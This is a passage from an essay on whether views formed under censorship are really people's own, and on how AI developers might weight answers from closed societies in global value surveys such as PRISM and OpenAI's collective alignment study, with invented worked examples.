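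The theory's boldest claim is that disadvantaged people will justify the system more than advantaged people do. Kesberg (2023), in *Finding (dis)advantaged system justifiers*, calls this a "paradoxical prediction". The prediction has not held up well as a general rule. The psychologist Mark Brandt tested it in 2013 with surveys of more than 150,000 people and found little support. In a New Zealand sample of 6,162 people, Asians and Pacific Islanders thought relations between ethnic groups were fairer than Europeans did. But they did not support the overall political system more than Europeans did, and Māori supported it least.

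Jost's theory also predicts that disadvantaged people who identify strongly with their own group will justify the system less, because defending the system means accepting that their group deserves its low status. *The Relationship Between Social Identification and System Justification* (Caricati, Owuamalam and colleagues, 2025) tested this by combining 84 papers covering 395,855 people. Among low-status groups, the average correlation between identifying with the group and justifying the system was 0.01, effectively zero. Among high-status groups it was 0.19, so people attached to a privileged group were somewhat more likely to defend the arrangements that favoured it.

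Some of the researchers on that analysis have developed a rival theory that people defend a system out of loyalty to a group, such as their country, or because they hope their group will rise within it. A correlation of zero doesn't confirm their theory either, although they found a positive link among low-status groups when status differences seemed stable or legitimate. The analysis also doesn't show whether disadvantaged people justify the system more or less than others do.

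Other evidence supports Jost's theory better. *Moderators of intergroup evaluation in disadvantaged groups* analysed data from 715,721 people in 14 countries. On tests of how quickly people associate groups with good or bad words, disadvantaged people tended to favour other groups over their own, as the theory predicts. But someone can make such an association without thinking that her group's treatment is fair.

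Buchanan and Levinson raise a more basic doubt. They ask why people who are disturbed by the thought of living in an unjust society would usually decide that it is just rather than try to change it. One possible answer is that trying to change it is often dangerous, but that would not show that the motive to see society as just is basic or universal.

Some disadvantaged people defend arrangements that harm them, but a developer can't infer from a respondent's poverty that she is one of them, or that a motive to defend existing arrangements explains her answer. If people have such a motive, well-off people in Denmark have it too.

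### The charge of epistemic imperialism

Critics of the claim that a person's view is not really her own often object less to the psychology behind it than to who is making it. The charge of epistemic imperialism is that outsiders with more power treat their own way of judging as the standard and dismiss what others know about their own lives.

The feminist scholar Chandra Talpade Mohanty gave an influential version in *Under Western Eyes*, first published in 1984. She found that much Western feminist writing presented an average "Third World woman" who was poor, ignorant, tradition-bound and a victim. Western women appeared by contrast as educated, modern and in control of their lives. Mohanty objected partly because this image hid important differences. For example, some middle-class Iranian women put on the veil during the 1979 revolution to show solidarity with working-class women. The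 new state later made veiling compulsory, so the number of women wearing veils could not show whether they were protesting or obeying the law.

In *Minds of Their Own* (2002), the philosopher Uma Narayan discusses women in a Sufi community in Delhi who veil and live in partial seclusion. They complained that the veil was uncomfortable and resented some limits on their education and movement, but they also valued veiling as a sign of modesty and of their family's standing. Narayan thinks they were bargaining within constraints, because they had to accept or refuse the parts they valued and the parts they disliked together. In her view, they were neither dupes nor simply prisoners. She points out that Western women also follow uncomfortable rules about their appearance, and few people conclude that these women can't make their own decisions.

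Ticking "agree" can be a bargain of this kind. Suppose the woman relies on the assistant to help her daughter with mathematics, and expects her government to block any assistant that criticises it. She agrees with the item because she would rather have an assistant that doesn't criticise the government than none, and propaganda may have had no influence on her answer.

The anthropologist Saba Mahmood studied a movement of women in Cairo who met in mosques to teach one another about Islam. In *Politics of Piety* (2005) she describes how they worked at becoming modest and patient, and wore the veil partly to train themselves. One of them kept attending religious lessons against her husband's wishes, arguing that her duty to God came first. Mahmood concludes that people can exercise agency by living by a norm as well as by resisting one, because living by a norm can also take effort and skill.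 Her study is a good reason not to assume that pious women are passive, but it doesn't show whether the norms they live by are fair to women.

Alison Jaggar, another philosopher, made this charge against Nussbaum in *Reasoning about Well-Being* (2006). She argues that Nussbaum's method leaves Nussbaum to decide whose preferences are too corrupted to count against her list, without subjecting her own judgement to similar scrutiny. Nussbaum talked with many poor women in India while developing the list, but she also chose how to interpret what they said. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* reports the related objection that Nussbaum's approach disregards the agency of women in poor countries by classing their preferences as adaptive.

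Khader takes these objections seriously but doesn't give up the idea of an adaptive preference. She lists mistakes that development practitioners tend to make, and each has an equivalent in an AI survey:

- **Treating a structural problem as a psychological one.** A woman never asks an assistant about politics. The practitioner thinks she has lost interest, but the police read her messages.
- **Misreading a trade-off.** A man accepts an assistant that records his conversations because it is the only one he can afford. The practitioner thinks he doesn't value privacy.
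- **Confusing difference with deprivation.** A respondent wants an assistant to consult her parents' wishes before it advises her on marriage. The practitioner thinks she has never learned to decide for herself, but she may regard marriage as a decision for the family.

The survey designers could discover the first two mistakes by asking one more question. The third is harder to correct, because the respondent and the practitioner may agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the respondent lacks anything important.

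### Could her disagreement ever count against the diagnosis?

Suppose an outsider tells the woman that her view comes from propaganda, and she denies it. He replies that a propagandised person would deny it. If she later agrees with him, he says that she is recovering. Nothing she says could change his mind, so he should not cite her answers as evidence.

The outsider is right that her denial is weak evidence. Suppose he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that propaganda alone explains her view. If he expects 90 per cent of people to reject the diagnosis whether or not it is true, her rejection leaves his estimate at 50 per cent. He needs a question that people would answer differently depending on whether the diagnosis was true. He could use the test suggested for readers of the foreign press, which is whether she can state the best argument against her own view. If he expects one in five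 people to do this well when the diagnosis is true, and three in five when it is false, her success should lower his estimate to 25 per cent. These figures are invented. An outsider who cannot suggest even a rough version of such a question has no way to find out that he is wrong.

### Do those who make it apply it to themselves?

Buchanan and Levinson observe that critics of ideology often seem to assume that they have escaped it. If ideology distorts everyone's judgement, it presumably distorts the critics' judgement too. If the critics can see through it, perhaps other people can as well.

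Rosen thinks this problem is manageable. We all look back on some of our own beliefs and decide that we held them for bad reasons, so it is coherent to judge a belief this way. Doing so requires no special vantage point, though anyone who does it can be wrong. Anyone who claims to know better than another person must justify the claim.

An AI developer's staff would find this uncomfortable, since many of them may have examined their belief in a free press no more closely than the Danish girl examined hers. Their employer's interests may also affect their judgement, sometimes in a direction critics don't expect. A company that hopes to sell its assistant in the closed society has a commercial motive to believe that residents sincerely and freely want a silent assistant, so it may be too quick to reject a diagnosis of propaganda.

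### Do people inside the society make it too?

Local people have also said that their compatriots' views are not really their own, often more harshly than outsiders have. Critics who object to outsiders saying this sometimes forget that. In the early 1900s the Bengali Muslim writer Rokeya Hossain told her countrywomen that their minds had become enslaved, and called their jewellery a badge of slavery. In the 1920s the Chinese writer Lu Xun published a story about Ah Q, a poor labourer who loses every fight and persuades himself each time that he has won. Many readers took Ah Q as a portrait of their country. Today's dissidents often say that censorship and schooling have misled their compatriots.

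This is a strong reply to the charge of epistemic imperialism. If an outsider refuses on principle to say that anyone was misled, he treats the dissident's account and the ministry's as two local opinions, although only the ministry can imprison the other side. His silence leaves the government's version unchallenged where a challenge is most needed. Narayan has also complained that people dismiss Indian feminists as Westernised. She traces her own feminism partly to her mother's unhappiness at home, which she noticed long before she read any feminist theory.

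Still, outsiders can easily pick a dissident who says what they want to hear, as some American officials did with Iraqi exiles before the 2003 invasion. A developer should therefore look for several independent local critics, and also listen to residents who know the critics' arguments and reject them.

Finding no local critics may not mean much. Buchanan and Levinson discuss "moral pioneers" such as the first British abolitionists, who saw a wrong that most people around them accepted. Such people tend to have enough social influence to be heard, a strong sense of themselves as moral, and enough security to survive losing their friends' approval. A closed society takes away that security, so its potential pioneers may keep quiet.

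Even a dissident who is right that her compatriots' views are not really their own usually wants to change their minds. She may be appalled if a foreign company cites her as a reason to give all of them, perhaps including her, less say in the values of an AI system.

### When an outsider might be entitled to say it

These objections don't rule out every diagnosis from abroad. An outsider has a reasonable case if he does the following:

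- He identifies a particular belief and the influence that produced it, instead of describing a whole people as brainwashed.
- He says beforehand what evidence would make him withdraw the claim.
- He uses the same standard on himself and on people who agree with him.
- He finds informed local people who make the diagnosis independently, and considers the replies of those who don't.
- He lets the person hear the claim and answer it safely.
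- He claims no more power over her than the diagnosis justifies.

An AI developer could meet several of these conditions for a narrow claim, such as that state television concealed the flood. It could publish its evidence and predict how many respondents would change their answers after learning the death toll. It could also ask its own staff the same questions about where their views came from, and pay local and exiled critics to challenge its conclusions.

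The developer would struggle to let each person reply. Interviewing every respondent would be expensive, and might be dangerous in a closed society. The developer could have its assistant conduct the interviews, but the police might read the transcripts, and a persuasive chatbot might talk a respondent into the developer's opinion while trying to discover hers. Respondents also can't vote the developer out, and may have no practical way to appeal against its judgement of them.

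The condition about power is the hardest to meet for a developer that wants to discount answers. If a journalist says that censorship misled the woman, she can ignore him, but a developer that reduces the weight of her answer for that reason has acted on the claim before she could contest it. The developer's evidence about the flood might justify telling her what happened and asking her again, but it would not show that her next answer was any less her own.

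## What each position would do to a worldwide survey on AI

AI companies and research groups have collected few answers from people in closed societies, and a developer can't discount or correct answers that nobody gave. It therefore helps to look at who took part before working out what a developer would do with the results under each position.

### Who takes part now

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), people ranked four possible replies to each of several sensitive questions and explained their choices. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds of online discussion about AI. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026), a version of Claude interviewed people about their hopes and fears. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records what people said they wanted from AI systems and how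 they rated the systems' replies.

| Project | People | Who could take part | Where they lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's study | About 1,000 | People who read English | 19 countries, about a third in the United States |
| Global Dialogues, 2025 | Over 6,000 | Online survey workers | 70 countries |
| Anthropic's interviews | 80,508 | People with a Claude.ai account | 159 countries |
| PRISM | 1,500 | Online survey workers who spoke English | 35 countries, about half in the United States or Britain |

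None of these projects describes adjusting for press freedom or censorship. OpenAI names nine countries where participants lived, and an appendix seems to add nine more. None of those 18 is a closed society. A longer list in the appendix includes China, Iran, Russia and Syria, but it seems to give participants' countries of origin.

PRISM also included many emigrants. According to *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), the 1,396 participants who rated replies were born in 75 countries but lived in 35. A developer who wanted to discount views formed under censorship would have to decide whether to go by country of birth or country of residence. If a woman left Iran at thirty, the developer could infer something about her schooling from the first and what news she can read now from the second.

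The two projects that cover more countries probably reached some people in closed societies, though not typical ones. The Global Dialogues recruit through Prolific, a company that pays people to answer research surveys online. The index calls its participants a representative sample of the globe. The Collective Intelligence Project is more careful in *Built on Shared Knowledge*, about the eighth round, where it says that the survey is not a nationally representative poll, that taking part required reliable internet access, and that 67 per cent of participants were under 35. Anthropic removed one barrier by interviewing people in 70 languages, but it had not made Claude available in mainland China.

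The results also don't bind anybody. OpenAI's staff turned participants' rankings into proposals, then adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. Anthropic says only that its interviews help to shape how it builds Claude. Giving a view more or less weight in one of these surveys therefore affects how much notice staff take of it, which is less influence than a vote would have.

### Weights that nobody chose

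If a survey never reaches someone, her view gets no weight, just as if the developer had discarded her answer. OpenAI's study and PRISM excluded people in closed societies who know only their own language, including those who hate their government, before the question of propaganda could come up.

The populations included in a survey can also have very unequal influence. Anthropic interviewed about 23,000 people in North America and about 5,000 in South Asia, or roughly 60 per million North Americans and two or three per million South Asians. A simple tally of the interviews would therefore give North America more than 20 times as much influence per person. Of the 1,500 participants in PRISM, 60 were born in Asia and 31 were Muslim, although Muslims make up about a quarter of the world's population.

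Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, avoided the difficulty of reaching people by starting with older surveys of national samples that trained interviewers had conducted face to face. They took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. They then used language models to turn each person's answers into imaginary requests for advice, each paired with one reply the person would probably like and one they would probably dislike.

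This method includes people in closed societies, but it creates a new imbalance. Iceland's 100 respondents represent about 400,000 people, and China's 100 represent 1.4 billion. This would badly distort a worldwide tally, though it does no harm if a developer trains a separate model for each country, as Agarwal and colleagues did in their tests.

Agarwal and colleagues come close to counting every sincere view as it stands. If a respondent said that men have more right to a job than women, the dataset includes arguments for that view, and the researchers leave others to decide what to do about such views. However, they kept only the questions about how people ought to live and dropped those about how the world is, such as whether elections are fair. That makes sense for teaching an AI system what people value, but someone who wanted to know which values rest on censored facts would also need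 the dropped questions.

The formula used to combine people's ratings can also give some ratings more weight than others. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked participants in OpenAI's study to rate criteria for a good reply from −10 to 10, and to add criteria of their own. To score a reply, they multiplied each criterion's mean rating by the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it. A criterion with a mean rating of 6 from 16 people would contribute 6 × 2 = 12 points, while one that a single participant wrote and rated 10 would contribute 10 points.

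This formula gives people with unusual opinions a good deal of influence. Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version of the data, which keeps about four highly rated, compatible criteria for each question. They acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among their participants. A lone dissident might therefore have a real effect on the full version but none on the short one, although neither gives her opinions less weight because of where she lives.

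Such choices are harder to see in ordinary training. Developers often pool many people's comparisons of replies and train one model to predict them. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites a proof that this amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it and that can underweight minorities. Freedman proposes building a small model of each person's preferences and having a "jury" of these models vote on replies under a published rule. In her simulations, changing either the jury or the rule could substantially change the outcome. Publishing both choices lets people object to them, though it doesn't make them fair.

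### One survey item in three countries

Suppose a developer did reach people in closed societies, and asked 1,000 people whether they agreed that "An AI assistant should decline to criticise the government of the user's country." Country A is closed, B is open, and C is in between. The figures are invented.

| Country | Respondents | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (closed) | 500 | 400 | 100 |
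| B (open) | 300 | 90 | 210 |
| C (mixed) | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 590 | 410 |

If a bare majority decides the matter, the developer's theory of whose views count settles what it builds.

| What the developer does | Share agreeing |
|---|---|
| Counts everyone equally | 59% |
| Halves the weight of everyone in A | 52% |
| Excludes A | 38% |
| Weights every country by its press freedom | 48% |
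| Discards agreement because of its content | 0% |
| Estimates informed views | Depends on how many people would change their minds |
| Sets a human rights limit | 59%, unless the limit removes the item |

Halving A's weight turns its 400 agreeing answers into 200, so 390 out of a total weight of 750 agree, and the item still passes. To find the weight *w* at which the majority disappears, we solve

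(400*w* + 190) / (500*w* + 500) = 1/2,

which gives *w* = 0.4. A developer who gave people in A a weight of 0.45 would build a silent assistant, and one who chose 0.35 would not. The theories of autonomy might tell a developer that the pupil's view is less her own than the reader's, but they provide no way to choose between 0.45 and 0.35.

The fourth row applies one scale to everybody in an attempt to answer the symmetry objection. Suppose A scores 25 out of 100 for press freedom, B scores 80 and C scores 50, and the developer uses weights of 0.25, 0.8 and 0.5. People who agree then hold 222 of the total weight of 465, or about 48 per cent. People in B, the open country, also lose a fifth of their weight because its press scores below 100.

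But a press-freedom score doesn't determine how much weight a person's answers should get. If the developer thought that nobody should lose more than half of her say, it could set each weight at 0.5 plus half of the score, giving 0.625, 0.9 and 0.75. The result would then be 55 per cent, and the item would pass. The score also describes a whole country, so the answers of the reader, who has followed the foreign press for years, are discounted as much as the pupil's.

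An informed-view correction changes people's answers but not the weight each person gets. To reach a tie, 90 of the 400 people in A who agree would have to change their minds, lowering agreement there by 18 points, from 80 to 62 per cent. If learning more also led 15 people in B to start agreeing, agreement in A would have to fall by 21 points for a tie.

As an illustration, we can apply the persuasion rate from the Beijing experiment, although it came from students answering different questions. If all 400 read uncensored news and 45 per cent of them changed their minds, the total would fall to 41 per cent. If only one in ten read it, 18 people would change their minds at the same rate, and the total would be 57 per cent. The first figure is closer to an informed preference, while the second is a better guess at the result of a new survey if A's government stopped censoring the news tomorrow.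 A developer should say which of these it is estimating.

A human rights limit doesn't change the count. It would remove a rule against telling users how many people died in the flood, but it would probably leave in place a rule against the assistant giving its own opinion of the government. That rule would pass with 59 per cent.

These differences are large because half of the respondents live in A. If only ten did, and the other 990 answered as people in B and C did, equal counting would give 38.4 per cent and excluding A would give 38. The developer's theory would make almost no difference, because the people who recruited the participants would already have given A's views very little weight.

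### The hundred people in A who disagree

A hundred people in A rejected the item even though their government taught them to accept it. If the developer halves A's weight, they count as 50 people, and if it excludes A, they count as none. The 90 people in B who agree with A's government keep their full weight in both cases.

The hundred may not mind the discount much on this item, since it moves the result toward their view. But suppose the survey also asks whether an assistant should warn users when officials can read the conversation. In A, 300 people say yes, as do 135 in B and 80 in C, where fewer people worry about it. Equal counting gives 51.5 per cent in favour. Giving A half weight lowers that to 49 per cent, so the people who most need the warning lose it because of a policy meant to protect them from their government.

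A defender of discounting could reply that the developer should discount only the answers that A's government has promoted. On the first item, the 400 agreeing answers would then count for half and the 100 others would count in full. That makes 390 out of 800 in agreement, or about 49 per cent, so the item fails. But the weight given to people in A would then depend on which answer they gave. The reader would lose half of his say even though he knows the arguments better than most people in B.

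PRISM offers some evidence about what happens to people whom a survey leaves out. Kirk and colleagues simulated groups of people choosing their favourite AI model, then checked how other participants had rated it. Letting only one kind of person choose tended to leave everyone else worse off. When only white Americans chose, people in the United States were slightly happier on average than when a representative group chose, but non-white participants were less happy. A developer could therefore exclude some people, see average satisfaction rise, and wrongly conclude that this had harmed no one. The simulation compared groups within one country, so we can only guess how large the effect would be between countries.

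Kirk and colleagues ask whether there are limits to "legitimate" human feedback, since people may lack information or want things that harm others. They recommend being open about individual disagreements before deciding how to combine people's feedback, but they don't propose any weights for it.

### Reporting each country separately

The simplest approach is for the developer to publish all three results, 80, 30 and 50 per cent, instead of only one. Readers who think A's answers deserve less weight can then calculate their own result, and nobody has to accept the developer's judgement of press freedom. The developer should also publish the number who disagreed in each country, so that a statement that "A agrees" doesn't hide the hundred people in A who disagreed.

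This needs much larger samples than most projects have. The eighth round of the Global Dialogues had 1,041 participants in 64 countries, an average of about 16 per country. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that 75 per cent of participants in Indonesia agreed that a guaranteed income would "breed laziness, corruption, and decadence", compared with 10 per cent of Buddhist participants. With only 16 people, though, a country's result could easily be 20 points off by chance. The organisation says it did not aim for statistical precision at the country level.

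Separate results can also become propaganda. A's government would gladly announce that 80 per cent of its citizens told a foreign company they wanted a silent assistant. The developer could print a note about censorship beside the figure, but newspapers in A would presumably leave it out. A developer that needs a single rule also still has to choose one after publishing the table.

### Asking people for their reasons

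People who tick the same box may want different things. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed the instructions that PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote for an imaginary AI system. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, but some meant citing sources, others meant following experts, and a few meant giving unpopular views. Many also distinguished what a system should do by default from what it should do if a user asks.

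That distinction could change the result of our survey item. Suppose that 150 of the people who agree in A, 50 in B and 40 in C mean only that an assistant shouldn't volunteer its opinion of the government, and don't mind it answering a user who asks. Then only 350 of the 1,000 respondents want the assistant to refuse a direct request, and the developer can reject that rule without discounting anybody's views.

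People's reasons can also explain answers that seem to conflict. In the eighth Global Dialogue, 57 per cent said that if AI automated many jobs, they would most want free public services for their community. But when asked how a global fund should deliver its help, 67 per cent chose direct cash payments to people. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust their governments to provide them. If so, a developer who looked only at the second answer would misunderstand what they value.

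Someone still has to interpret what people write. When Sepúlveda Coelho had a second person independently classify a tenth of the answers, the two agreed only moderately. Stated wishes also may not predict well what people like in practice. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between what participants had earlier said was important and how they rated the replies they received. The woman in the closed society might agree with the item and then give the highest rating to an assistant that answers her question about the flood frankly. A developer could learn a lot from showing her both kinds of reply.

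Asking for reasons helps less with the pupil, because her textbook gave her the reasons along with the conclusion. Her answer would at least show the developer which factual claim to check.

### Informing everyone before the survey

The developer could instead brief everyone on both sides of the question and count the answers equally. This would be affordable. PRISM paid £9 an hour, and at that rate half an hour of extra reading for 1,000 people would cost £4,500, plus writing and translation. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* already take 15 to 60 minutes, and OpenAI says future studies need to give participants more context and more time to deliberate.

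A half-hour briefing is much shorter than the months of reading that changed opinions in Beijing, though the developer would at least be paying participants to read. The developer could test the briefing by giving it to a random half of the participants in each country before they answer, and to the rest afterwards. With 250 people in each half of country A's sample, chance would usually produce a difference of no more than about eight points, so a difference of 18 would be clear enough.

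If the briefing has no effect, the developer can't conclude that A's residents are well informed. They may not have believed it, since their government has taught them to distrust a foreign company's account of the flood. Reading it may also be dangerous, in which case the developer should find a safer way to reach people or leave the briefing out, even if that makes the survey less informative.

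### Separate defaults for each region

OpenAI suggests that future work might define several defaults, each reflecting different values. In our example, an assistant in A would decline to criticise the government, an assistant in B would not, and C would need a tie-break. This would answer the complaint about multiplied influence, because people in B would no longer have to live with a rule that A's government had taught its citizens to want.

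The hundred dissenters would be worse off. In the worldwide survey they had 310 allies in B and C, but if they vote only with their compatriots, they lose by four to one. A human rights limit could guarantee them an answer about the flood, but they would still be outvoted on everything else.

Developers probably also cannot build good regional defaults for closed societies at present. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes training country-specific reward models, programs that predict how people will rate a reply. The PRISM dataset provided enough comparisons for only seven countries: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada.

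The survey-based data covers more places, but training on it has had mixed results. It moved Agarwal and colleagues' models for five countries 16 to 28 per cent closer to independent measures of those countries' values. But the models still resembled one another, and kept only about 18 per cent of the real variation between countries. People in India and Japan usually picked the trained model's replies as more typical of their country's values than the original model's, while in Brazil the difference was too small to be sure of.

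Those evaluators judged what is typical rather than what they wanted for themselves. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a model that treats each user as holding her country's average values risks stereotyping her. That risk is greatest for someone like the dissident in A, who disagrees with most people around her.

If a respondent wants an assistant that criticises the government, letting users change the default would help her more than any adjustment to the survey. She could choose that setting while her neighbour keeps an assistant that doesn't criticise the government. This would work only if the police couldn't see which setting she had chosen.
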